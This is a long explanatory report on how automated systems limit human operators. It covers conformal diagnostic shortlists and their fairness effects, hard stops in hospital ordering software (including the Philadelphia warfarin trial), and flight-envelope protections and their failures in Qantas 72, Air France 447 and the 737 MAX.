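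Expected utility ranks options consistently only after someone has put a number on each outcome. Sawant and Stensrud show that one reasonable-looking scale puts strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while another reverses the order. Their approach doesn't determine how bad each outcome is.

Patients who didn't know which disease they had might well choose the shortlist, because it raises their chance of a correct diagnosis from 77% to 84%. That is a strong reason to accept some errors caused by the shortlist omitting the right answer, but it depends on the chance improving for everyone.

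### Unequal harm and changing populations

An average harm rate of 3% could mean 1% for four-fifths of patients and 11% for the rest. Straitouri and colleagues' method controls only the average, and they warn that this could lead to significant disparities between groups.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that shortlists can help people with some groups of cases more than others. They randomly assigned 600 people to work with or without lists on one of three tasks. They offered the lists only as advice and told those who had them the expected coverage. Some people saw ordinary conformal lists, and others saw lists adjusted to have the same coverage for each group.

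Each figure below is the improvement in the odds of a correct answer for the group that gained most, divided by the improvement for the group that gained least. A value of 1 means both groups gained equally.

| Task | Groups compared | Ordinary lists | Lists with equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from a photograph | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupation from a biography | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
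| Emotion from a recording | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage widened the gap between groups in all three tasks. When a classifier does badly on one group, the system has to lengthen that group's lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are less helpful. In the photograph task, the largest difference in average list length between age groups grew from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend giving groups lists of similar length. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Beyond Procedure*, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using language models in place of people. The models reproduced the main pattern from the human experiments, but this doesn't show that in other tasks they use lists as people do.

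The recommendation to equalise list lengths may be dangerous in a strict system, where doctors can't correct a list that omits the right diagnosis. If the classifier does worse on older patients and their lists are the same length as other patients', their lists will omit the right diagnosis more often. Equal coverage would equalise the rate of omissions but would give doctors less help with older patients. A hospital could instead apply the harm limit to each group separately, but a 1% limit would require at least 99 past cases from every group.

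The harm rate can also change after calibration, even if the patients and the lists stay the same. In the 100-case example, the shortlist omits the right answer 5 times, and the expert would have got 3 of those cases right. If the hospital later hires doctors who would get all 5 right, the harm rate rises from 3% to 5%. As with negative consultations, the rate would fall if the hospital's doctors lost skill.

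### Letting the person propose first

Some later designs reverse the order, so the person proposes a list and the machine edits it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025), the designer sets two targets. The machine may remove the right answer in at most a share ε of the cases where the person's list contains it, and must add the right answer in at least a share 1 − δ of the cases where the list omits it.

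Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists meeting both targets use two thresholds, one for answers the person proposed and another for the rest. For the earlier patient with sudden breathlessness, the classifier gave pneumonia 52%, heart failure 31%, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 12% and a blood clot in the lung 5%. The doctor proposes heart failure and a clot. If the system keeps her suggestions when their probability is at least 3%, but adds other diagnoses only when theirs is at least 40%, the final list is heart failure, a clot and pneumonia. The earlier shortlist would have excluded the clot, but this one keeps it because the doctor suggested it. The designer sets the first threshold using past cases in which the person's list contained the right answer, and the second using cases in which it didn't.

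The joint lists did well in tests on photographs and synthetic patient records. Each entry gives the share of lists that contained the right answer, followed by their average length:

| Test | Person's list | AI's list | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisiest photographs | 80.1%, 2.00 | 90.7%, 1.65 | 90.2%, 1.49 |
| Synthetic patients, with GPT-5 | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 |
| Synthetic patients, with GPT-4o | 87%, 1.95 | 90%, 9.12 | 93%, 3.14 |

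However, nobody used the system in these tests. For each photograph, the list standing in for a person's contained the two labels that people had chosen most often, and the lists for patients came from a rule-based diagnostic program. The results show that combining the two sources can produce shorter lists, but not that doctors would make better final choices from them.

Noorani and colleagues also offer a version that keeps adjusting its thresholds, so new cases don't need to resemble the old ones. If ε is 5%, the machine loosens the first threshold by 0.095 each time it removes a right answer that the person proposed, and tightens it by 0.005 each time it keeps one. These changes balance when it removes one in 20 of these right answers. This works even if doctors change their behaviour, for example by proposing longer lists because they expect the machine to trim them. But the hospital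 has to learn the true answer after each case. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so most of the errors could fall on one group of patients.

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to conversations in which both sides revise their lists. Users can define harm themselves. They might count every omission of a right answer that the person has ever proposed, or only omissions of a right answer proposed twice in a row. The guarantee is weak at first. If the thresholds move in steps of 0.1, the harm rate could be 11 percentage points above its target after 100 cases and 1.1 points above after 1,000.

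To test this version, the researchers asked 50 people to count shapes in cluttered images shown for one second. Participants gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list, looked at the image again for half a second and revised their range. After the AI replied again, they gave a final range. In the group with a 5% harm target, people who started with the right answer abandoned it 5.1% of the time when the AI's lists included it and 35.3% of the time when a list omitted it. Participants were always free to keep their own answer, so an omission can do harm even when the list is only advice.

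Part of the difference may be because the AI omitted the right answer more often on harder images, where people were less sure of themselves. Participants were randomly assigned to different harm targets, and comparing these groups provides better evidence. People whose AI had a 30% target gave up right answers more often than those with a 5% target.

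## Hard stops in medical ordering systems

Hospitals already restrict what doctors can order, mostly through fixed rules in the software for ordering drugs and tests. These rules lack the statistical guarantees that researchers have developed for computed shortlists. But hospitals have used them with real patients, so their use provides better evidence than experiments with photographs or games about what happens when a limit blocks a correct order.

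### How the software blocks an order

When a doctor places an order, the ordering system checks it against the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies and previous tests. If the order matches a rule, the system holds it and shows a message. The doctor can then proceed only in the ways the system's designer has allowed.

| Exit | What the doctor has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order something else | The hospital has removed a rarely useful blood test from the list |
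| Stated reason | Enter a reason that the program accepts | An antibiotic order goes through if its purpose is to prevent a particular pneumonia |
| Phone call | Call the pharmacy or laboratory | The laboratory repeats a test only if the doctor phones |
| Second approver | Get someone else to agree | The laboratory director has to approve a costly test |

Writers on medical software use the term "hard stop" loosely. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* (Lewkowicz, Wohlbrandt and Boettinger, 2020) applies it both to alerts that need only a click and to rules that send the doctor to the laboratory director. The alerts are soft stops, because a doctor can click through them. A requirement to give a reason is also a soft stop if the program accepts anything the doctor types, but it is much closer to a hard stop if the program accepts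 only one answer.

Someone also has to maintain the rules. Hospitals can buy lists of drug interactions graded by severity, but they still have to decide which interactions trigger an alert and how forceful it should be. These decisions vary between hospitals, even for interactions that a national panel rated very high priority. Hard stops are rare, even for severe interactions.

### The warfarin trial in Philadelphia

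Warfarin slows blood clotting. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so patients who take both are more likely to bleed. Brian Strom led a trial of a hard stop for this pair at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, he called the interaction one of the very few that researchers had shown to matter.

In the trial, which began in August 2006, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, to one of two groups. For the control group, the hospitals kept their usual practice of having a pharmacist phone anyone who ordered both drugs. Clinicians in the other group saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get past it by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis*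 pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weakened immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because it blocked the order unless the clinician used a deliberately inconvenient override.

The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had triggered the alert within ten minutes.

| | Near-hard stop | Usual practice |
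|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered | 83 | 128 |
| Reorders that were for warfarin alone | 78 | 121 |

After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the near-hard stop (95% confidence interval 67% to 95.5%). Most alerts have a much smaller effect, given how often doctors override soft warnings. But clinicians still reordered the drug after 43% of the near-hard stops, and the published counts don't show how many of those reorders were justified.

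#### Why the trial ended early

The university's ethics board first objected to the trial because it thought the stop would obviously work, so leaving half the clinicians with usual practice seemed unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that someone monitored patients for harm. In February 2007 the board ended the trial because four patients whose clinicians had the near-hard stop had to wait for a drug they needed promptly, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in the other two.

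The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought the clinicians had probably been distracted partway through the order and never phoned the pharmacist. David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was especially concerned about the antibiotic because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that the delay put those patients at greater risk than the interaction did.

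Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients was harmed, while Strom told HealthExec that the intervention had caused harm. The trial's paper calls the delays clinically important.

#### Weighing the delays against the benefit

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 near-hard-stop alerts would have ended without a reorder. Instead, 111 did, about 85 more. That works out to one known delay for roughly every 21 extra orders that clinicians dropped.

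That ratio probably overstates how well the stop worked. The trial counted a success when a doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That would have included a distracted doctor who forgot to phone about a drug her patient urgently needed, as well as one who reordered the drug an hour later.

Most dropped orders would not have injured anyone, either. *Warfarin Interactions With Antibiotics in the Ambulatory Care Setting* examined outpatients' INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots. Doctors usually aim for an INR of 2 to 3 in people on warfarin, and bleeding becomes more likely when it is well above that range. Among patients who took warfarin with this antibiotic or with metronidazole, which also interferes with the breakdown of warfarin, 8.6% later had an INR of 5 or more, compared with 2.6% of a group of sick patients used for comparison. If the same difference applied to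 the 85 dropped orders, the stop would have prevented about five high readings, most of which would not have led to a serious bleed. The estimate is rough because hospital patients are sicker but have more frequent blood tests. Even so, the benefit appears modest when weighed against four delayed treatments.

The hospitals abandoned the near-hard stop, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). When Penn Medicine described the results, pharmacists were again calling about orders for both drugs, and about 300 patients a year still received both. The combination was sometimes the right treatment, such as for patients with HIV.

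### Hard stops compared with soft stops

TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises results from 32 studies reviewed in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018). Care improved on the targeted measure in 11 of the 15 studies of how care was delivered, and half of the studies of patients' health found a benefit. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients, fewer allergic drug reactions and fewer unnecessary scans for back pain.

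Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In the fourth, the alerts reminded staff to renew orders for physically restraining patients, and both kinds worked about equally well.

No study compared adverse events between hard and soft stops. This is a serious gap, because the main argument for a soft stop is that it does less damage when the rule is wrong. The review is therefore evidence that hard stops change behaviour more, but it can't show whether the extra change is worth the extra risk.

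Some clinicians also found ways around the stops. Three of the ten studies that looked at users' experiences found poor acceptance. In one, doctors had to record the aim of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, and some stopped using that type of note. In another, staff may have been entering false data to stay below the threshold for the stop. When a hospital made a pain assessment compulsory, many staff clicked through it the fastest way, even if this left contradictory records. Such workarounds can make a hard stop worse than having no rule, because other clinicians may later rely on the false entries.

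In studies where hard stops were better accepted, researchers tended to credit user involvement, repeated redesign and quick responses to complaints. In one study, they thought it helped that the stops appeared rarely.

Newer reviews have not filled the gap on adverse events. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, but covered only alerts that clinicians were free to answer as they chose, which excludes strict hard stops. Bell and colleagues cite the Philadelphia delays as a warning to designers. They found favourable studies of both passive alerts and alerts that interrupt the doctor, but only the latter had support from randomised trials.

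### Milder restrictions

#### Taking tests off the list

A hospital can limit orders without interrupting doctors if it removes a test from the list they choose from. Lewkowicz and colleagues found that an existing classification of 53 decision-support tools had no place for this, so they added a category called "restriction of choice". In every study they put in that category, removing an option reduced laboratory tests and costs. In one, a hospital stopped doctors from ordering daily routine tests through its standard admission forms and saved $26,416 in two months.

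These savings may be overstated, because most studies in the review did not count the cost of building and maintaining the system. Falling costs also don't show whether any patient missed a useful test. A removed option is harder to notice than a blocked one, so a doctor who needs the test may not complain.

In primary care, results have been more mixed. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of attempts to reduce care of little benefit. Changes to order sets and lists of preferred orders had favourable results in 5 of 13 studies, and alerts in 12 of 28. No study found that either approach made matters worse. Many of the list changes were less restrictive than removing a test, so their weaker results don't show that removal fails.

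#### Phoning the laboratory

Gary Procop and colleagues tested a system that blocked duplicate orders for any of more than 1,200 laboratory tests until the doctor called the laboratory. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors overrode only 3% of these blocks and that the hospital saved $183,586 over two years. The savings figure accounts for materials and laboratory staff but not for the doctors' time on the phone.

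The 3% override rate could mean that nearly all the duplicates were pointless, or that doctors gave up useful tests because phoning was too much trouble. The first explanation is plausible because the laboratory already had a recent result, but the override rate isn't enough to tell which is right.

In a comparison that Lewkowicz and colleagues cite from the same group, hard stops saved $16.08 per alert and a softer "smart alert" saved $3.52. A hospital that cares only about the cost of duplicates would choose the hard stop. If a doctor's call took ten minutes and her time cost $100 an hour, each call would use up about $17. At an override rate of 3%, that is only 50 cents per alert. At the 43% reorder rate in the warfarin trial, it would be about $7 if everyone who reordered had phoned. (The call length and hourly cost are invented.)

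#### Marking duplicates in red

Horng and colleagues tried a visual cue that did not block orders. In the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the ordering system put a red border around the checkbox of any order that someone had already placed during the visit. The doctor saw the border before making the order, whereas most alerts appear afterwards.

Unintentional duplicate laboratory orders fell from 4,485 in the year before the change to 2,731 in the year after, a 49% drop after adjustment for trends and how busy the department was. Duplicate scans fell by 40% after adjustment. Duplicate drug orders, which were already rare, did not change significantly.

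The study had no comparison group, so something else could have contributed to the drop. The researchers also counted a duplicate only when staff cancelled one of two identical orders. They would have missed duplicates that nobody noticed, and would have recorded an improvement if staff had merely become less likely to cancel. Even so, the drop was large and immediate, and the red border left doctors free to repeat a test when they had a reason.

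#### Opioid limits and default quantities

A default fills in an answer, such as the number of tablets, but the doctor can choose any other option. Defaults can still affect a lot of orders. In one study reviewed by Lewkowicz and colleagues, a software change accidentally switched the pre-selected blood count to a version with an extra analysis. Costs rose by an average of $293 a day, or about $6,700 over the 23 days the study covered.

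A 2017 North Carolina law limited a patient's first opioid prescription to five days for acute pain or seven days after surgery, but did not specify how hospitals should enforce these limits. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, Blackburn, Joniak-Grant and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 hospital administrators and 38 prescribers and found that hospitals had built the limits into their record systems as passive reminders, soft stops, hard stops and pre-filled quantities.

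The administrators mainly wanted to comply with the law, while prescribers worried about treating pain. Two years after the law passed, many prescribers still asked how it applied to refills. The law allowed a second prescription of any length, but not a refill attached to the first. A doctor who misunderstands this may mistake a pre-filled quantity for the legal maximum. The interviews provide no figures on whether any of the designs reduced prescribing or left patients in pain, so they can't show whether defaults work better than hard stops.

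### When a hard stop does more good than harm

These cases suggest a way to compare a hard stop with a milder alternative, such as a warning or a pharmacist's call. Let e be the share of blocked orders that are legitimate exceptions. Among the other orders, let g be the extra share that the hard stop prevents, and B the average harm avoided each time. Among the exceptions, let d be the chance that the stop causes a serious delay, and D the harm of that delay. Leaving aside the doctors' time, the hard stop is better if

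(1 − e) × g × B > e × d × D

Suppose g is 40% and d is 10%. If 5% of blocked orders are legitimate, the hard stop is better unless a delay is at least 76 times as bad as an order that should have been stopped. If half are legitimate, that threshold falls to 4 times. Each condition for using a hard stop changes part of this comparison.

A hard stop needs a near-certain rule, because a rule that rarely identifies real danger prevents little harm. Strom's example of a good use is blocking prescriptions for pregnant women of isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects. The warfarin rule is less certain because most patients who take warfarin with the interacting drug never have a dangerously high INR. The data also have to be right. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts for newer blood thinners in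 which 16 of 243 alerts were false because of incomplete data. A hard stop would have wrongly blocked those 16 prescriptions.

**Few legitimate exceptions.** The duplicate-test stop seems to meet this condition, although the 3% override rate isn't proof. The warfarin stop did not, because doctors can sometimes prescribe the two drugs together safely enough to manage. *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, by Malone, Horn and colleagues, explains that they can do this by checking the INR more often and adjusting the warfarin dose. The designers had allowed for patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but a doctor treating an active infection had to phone.

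**A fast exit.** A phone call to get past the stop was acceptable for duplicate laboratory tests but too slow for some patients in Philadelphia. It also depended on a busy doctor remembering to call. Under the hospitals' usual practice, the pharmacist called, which reminded distracted doctors. A designer could keep the stop and have the blocked order alert the pharmacist automatically, which would reduce d without making the stop easier to click through. None of these studies tested that design.

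A hard stop should leave the doctor a safe alternative. When the laboratory blocks a duplicate test, the doctor can usually use the earlier result, and a patient who can't take isotretinoin can try another acne treatment. But if trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is the best drug for a serious infection, the substitute may be worse than the drug interaction the stop is meant to prevent. Doing nothing counts as an alternative only if the patient can safely wait.

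The Philadelphia researchers found the four delays, which their main measure would have missed, because the ethics board had required them to look. In the pilot trial of blood-thinner alerts, staff quickly found and fixed two errors in how the alerts worked. A hospital that counts only blocked orders would miss such problems, so it also needs to check what happened to the patients whose orders it blocked. For the exceptions, this means looking for counterfactual harm, which is easier here than with a diagnostic shortlist because the system records the order the doctor tried to place.

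Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. The duplicate-test stop is slow to override, but it rarely blocks anything urgent. A hard stop on an emergency drug would need a very fast override even if exceptions were rare, because a single delay could be fatal.

### Machine-learned models and hard stops

No machine-learned model is publicly known to trigger a hard stop in patient care today, though a hospital could have set one up without publishing it. The hard stops described above use fixed rules, such as blocking a specific drug combination or a duplicate test.

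A language model triggers the red pop-up in Penda Health's AI Consult, but the pop-up is only a soft stop, so clinicians can proceed without following its advice. If they had been required to follow it, the 4% of red alerts that reviewers judged unsafe or inappropriate would have pushed them towards worse care or delayed a reasonable plan.

Horng and colleagues suggest using machine-learned predictions in passive cues like their red border, with some explanation of how the model reached them. They argue that an imperfect model would be acceptable in this role because a person still makes the decision. Automation bias weakens that argument, since people often follow wrong suggestions even when they are free to ignore them.

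A model could improve a hard stop by making it more selective. Malone (2023) led a project to build drug-interaction alerts that depend on the patient's characteristics as well as the two drugs. A model might do the same for warfarin by estimating which patients are likely to bleed and letting other patients' orders through. But pharmacists can read and check a fixed rule before a hospital turns it on, whereas they would have to test a model on past patients and retest it whenever the developer updated it or the hospital's patients changed.

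## Limits built into aircraft controls

A hospital's hard stop can block an order while the doctor considers alternatives, but an aircraft keeps moving, so a limit on its controls has to replace an unsafe command with a safe one immediately. Aviation has the longest record of machines that limit operators in this way but otherwise leave them in charge. Airbus (2023) traces its full set of limits to the A320, which introduced digital fly-by-wire controls to Airbus airliners in 1988. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the movements of the pilot's stick and send electrical signals to the surfaces that steer the plane.

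Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, explains that the Airbus A330 limits pitch, roll, speed, the load on the aircraft and the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. While the protection is working, an A330 can't stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back. The pilots alone still make decisions such as which airport to divert to.

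### The closest safe command

A limit has to take effect before the aircraft reaches the danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) therefore calls a state safe only if the aircraft is within its limits now and the controls can keep it there. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second over flat ground, and a full pull-up slows the descent by 20 metres per second every second. It needs 100² / (2 × 20) = 250 metres to level off. At 240 metres it is still undamaged, but it will hit the ground even with a full pull-up.

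Write V(x) for the smallest margin the aircraft would have if someone flew it as safely as possible from its current state x. In the example, V is 50 metres at a height of 300 metres and zero at 250. A simple filter, described in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), leaves the operator's command alone while V is above zero and switches to the most protective command when V reaches zero. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) gives a smoother version, which interferes as little as possible:

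- if V(x) > 0, command = u_p
- if V(x) = 0, command = the u in U_safe(x) that makes ‖u − u_p‖² smallest

Here u_p is the pilot's command, and U_safe(x) is the set of commands that keep V from falling below zero. This is the option set, written C(x) earlier. If the pilot's command is already in this set, it is the closest safe command, so the system doesn't change it.

Suppose that at the edge of the safe region, any command from 10° per second nose-down to 2° per second nose-up is safe, and full nose-down is the most protective. (The figures are invented.)

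| Situation | Pilot's command | Switching filter | Closest safe command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the safe region | 6° up | 6° up | 6° up |
| At the edge | 1° up | 10° down | 1° up |
| At the edge | 6° up | 10° down | 2° up |

Airliners generally use fixed thresholds for each limit instead of computing V, but the aim is the same. Both methods need accurate data on the aircraft's state. The formula doesn't account for sensor faults, so if x is wrong, the filter can replace a safe command with a dangerous one.

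### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft limits

Airbus pilots can't force the aircraft past the limits while the protections are working. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus*, a comparison written for pilots, calls these hard limits. A backup mode called direct law removes them, but pilots can't select it with a switch. They can disable some protections by turning off the computers or sensors those protections rely on, but a pilot in a sudden dive may not have time to do this.

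Boeing took a different approach when it introduced fly-by-wire on the 777. According to Airways Magazine, the controls resist and the cockpit gives warnings as the aircraft nears its limits, but the pilot can exceed those limits in an emergency. In this report's terms, the limits are soft stops. Boeing states that the pilot is the final authority.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers can't foresee every emergency. Aviation Today (1999) reports that Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot at the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that a pilot might need to exceed the Airbus limit of 2.5 g (2.5 times the force of gravity) to avoid hitting a mountain, even if doing so might damage the aircraft. Supporters also cite a China Airlines 747SP whose crew pulled well over 2.5 g to recover after it went out of control over the Pacific in 1985. But that aircraft had no envelope protection, and an Airbus-style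 limit might have kept it out of such a steep dive.

The mountain example is also weaker than it looks, because an airliner approaching an airport among mountains is often flying too slowly to reach the 2.5 g limit. At speed v, a wing can produce a load of at most about (v/v_s)² g, where v_s is the slowest speed at which the aircraft can fly level. At 1.3 times v_s the maximum is about 1.7 g, and the 2.5 g limit matters only above about 1.6 times v_s. Below that speed, the stall determines how hard the aircraft can climb, and a pilot gains nothing by overriding a stall limit. A hard limit may even help, because the pilot can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the available lift without having to judge how close the wing is to stalling.

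The other arguments for hard limits are more practical. Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* points out that human error contributes to most airline accidents, and that using the same limits on every model since the A320 has made training and maintenance cheaper. Accident records can't easily settle the dispute, because Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways. SKYbrary's *SE040* describes an industry safety measure under which new designs should have protection against stalls and steep banks, using either kind of limit.

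### A system that pulls up for the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, are concentrating on a target or have passed out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Ground-collision warnings have saved many lives, but according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's VAIL project, they fail when a pilot is disoriented, distracted or unable to control the aircraft.

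The US Air Force therefore fitted many of its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists its three design rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
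2. Do not interfere. Pilots must still be able to fly low, use weapons and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last, although it is the system's purpose, so the designers have to accept some crashes if preventing them would require manoeuvres that break either of the first two rules. A system that often pulled up during low flying would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would probably turn it off.

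Automatic recovery can also interfere less than a warning. In the earlier example, the aircraft needs 250 metres to level off. If a pilot takes two seconds to react, a warning has to sound at 450 metres, so a pilot flying low on purpose would often hear it needlessly. An automatic system can wait until just above 250 metres.

A pilot who disagrees with an Auto GCAS recovery can interrupt it by holding a switch on the control stick. If the pilot does nothing, the recovery goes ahead, so the system still protects a pilot who can't respond. In the warfarin trial in Philadelphia, by contrast, a doctor became distracted and did nothing, which left her patient without a drug.

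*Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes cockpit video of one such case, considered the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count available, crediting the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory, which helped develop the system, also says it can prevent 98% of these crashes. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is nearly certain if the pilot was unconscious but less so if the pilot might have pulled up a moment later. The count also leaves out unnecessary recoveries, so it doesn't measure how well the system follows its second rule.

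### Qantas 72: a limit acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data units began sending false values. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the upset that followed to a flaw in how the flight computers compared the units' readings. The computers normally averaged the angles of attack from the first two units. If either differed too much from the other readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single false spike, but the computers could accept a second spike that came 1.2 seconds after the first.

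Two minutes after the fault began, the computers responded to a false angle of attack by pushing the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick immediately, but it had no effect for about two seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down again, and the stick still had no effect at first.

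The captain had better information than the computers were using. His display was fluctuating, so he was flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display, which were steady. The hard limit prevented him from acting on that information. But an override would probably have come too late to prevent most of the injuries, since the first nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. Better data checking was the more useful remedy, and Airbus redesigned that part of the software.

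The aircraft had three sensors, but spares alone weren't enough. The rule for comparing their readings also had to work for faults that nobody had seen before. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have caused anything worse. The case is therefore weak evidence against hard limits in general, especially as nobody can count the stalls that the protections prevented in those hours.

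### Air France 447: protections that dropped out

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed from normal law to alternate law, a backup mode without full protection. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

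Removing the protection was reasonable, since a limit based on false speed readings could have pushed the nose down for no reason. But the pilots lost it when their instruments were least reliable. The change appeared as a message on the screen, and one pilot read it aloud. French investigators thought the other pilot may not have understood what it meant, and may have relied on the common belief that the aircraft could not stall.

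The stall warning made this worse. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the pilots didn't respond correctly. It then stopped because the measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

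Pilots therefore need more disclosure than a displayed message. They need to know which limits remain and what they now have to do themselves, and they need practice at doing it. Neither co-pilot had trained to handle a stall at high altitude. Airbus (2023) says that it has offered more alerts and protections in alternate law since 2020. These should help, though a pilot still has to notice when protection has changed.

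### The 737 MAX: one sensor and an unusable override

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle more like the older models. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS could work against a pilot's command, though it wasn't a hard limit of the kind Airbus uses.

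The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its automatic flight-control software, MCAS, used only one at a time. In October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. In March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

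Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first crash, so the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening without knowing the system existed. Pulling back on the control column, which stopped some automatic nose-down movements on older 737s, didn't stop MCAS. Pilots could raise the nose with a switch on the column, but MCAS could start again five seconds later.

Pilots could override MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the stabiliser. A different crew had used them to deal with the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. The Ethiopian crew also used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override that works in a simulator at normal speed may therefore not work in the emergency it is needed for.

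Boeing's redesign compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and lets MCAS act only once each time the angle becomes high. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can counter it by pulling on the column. Boeing had long favoured leaving final authority with the pilot, but under the original design this did little to help crews who didn't know about MCAS or couldn't use the override.

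### Why a diagnosis or a sentence is harder to limit

Designers can specify an aircraft's limits fairly precisely because the limits are physical. A wing stalls at an angle that doesn't depend on who is flying, and engineers can measure it in test flights. They can also calculate where a command will take the aircraft over the next few seconds. Pilots rarely have a legitimate reason to exceed a limit, for example by stalling an airliner.

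A vane on an aircraft measures the angle of the airflow directly, but doctors have no equally direct way to detect pneumonia, and a treatment that is dangerous for one patient may be the best one for another. Replacing a command with the closest safe one also requires a way to measure how close two options are. Pitch is measured in degrees, but no obvious scale shows whether levofloxacin or doxycycline is closer to amoxicillin. Prison sentences are measured in months, but no test can find the month at which a sentence becomes unjust, and people disagree about where that limit should be.

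*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) nevertheless proposes extending safety filters to people's interactions with learned AI systems. The proposed filter limits the AI's actions but not the person's. It has a fallback policy that tries only to avoid disaster, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still work after the AI's next action, and a rule for replacing actions that fail the check. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave, so the filter would change the instruction to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

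The calculation depends on an assumption about how people will behave. If it allows for every possible action, the filter will intervene constantly, but if it allows only for sensible ones, the guarantee won't cover a reckless user. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using AI models to predict a plausible range of behaviour and then planning for the worst case within it.

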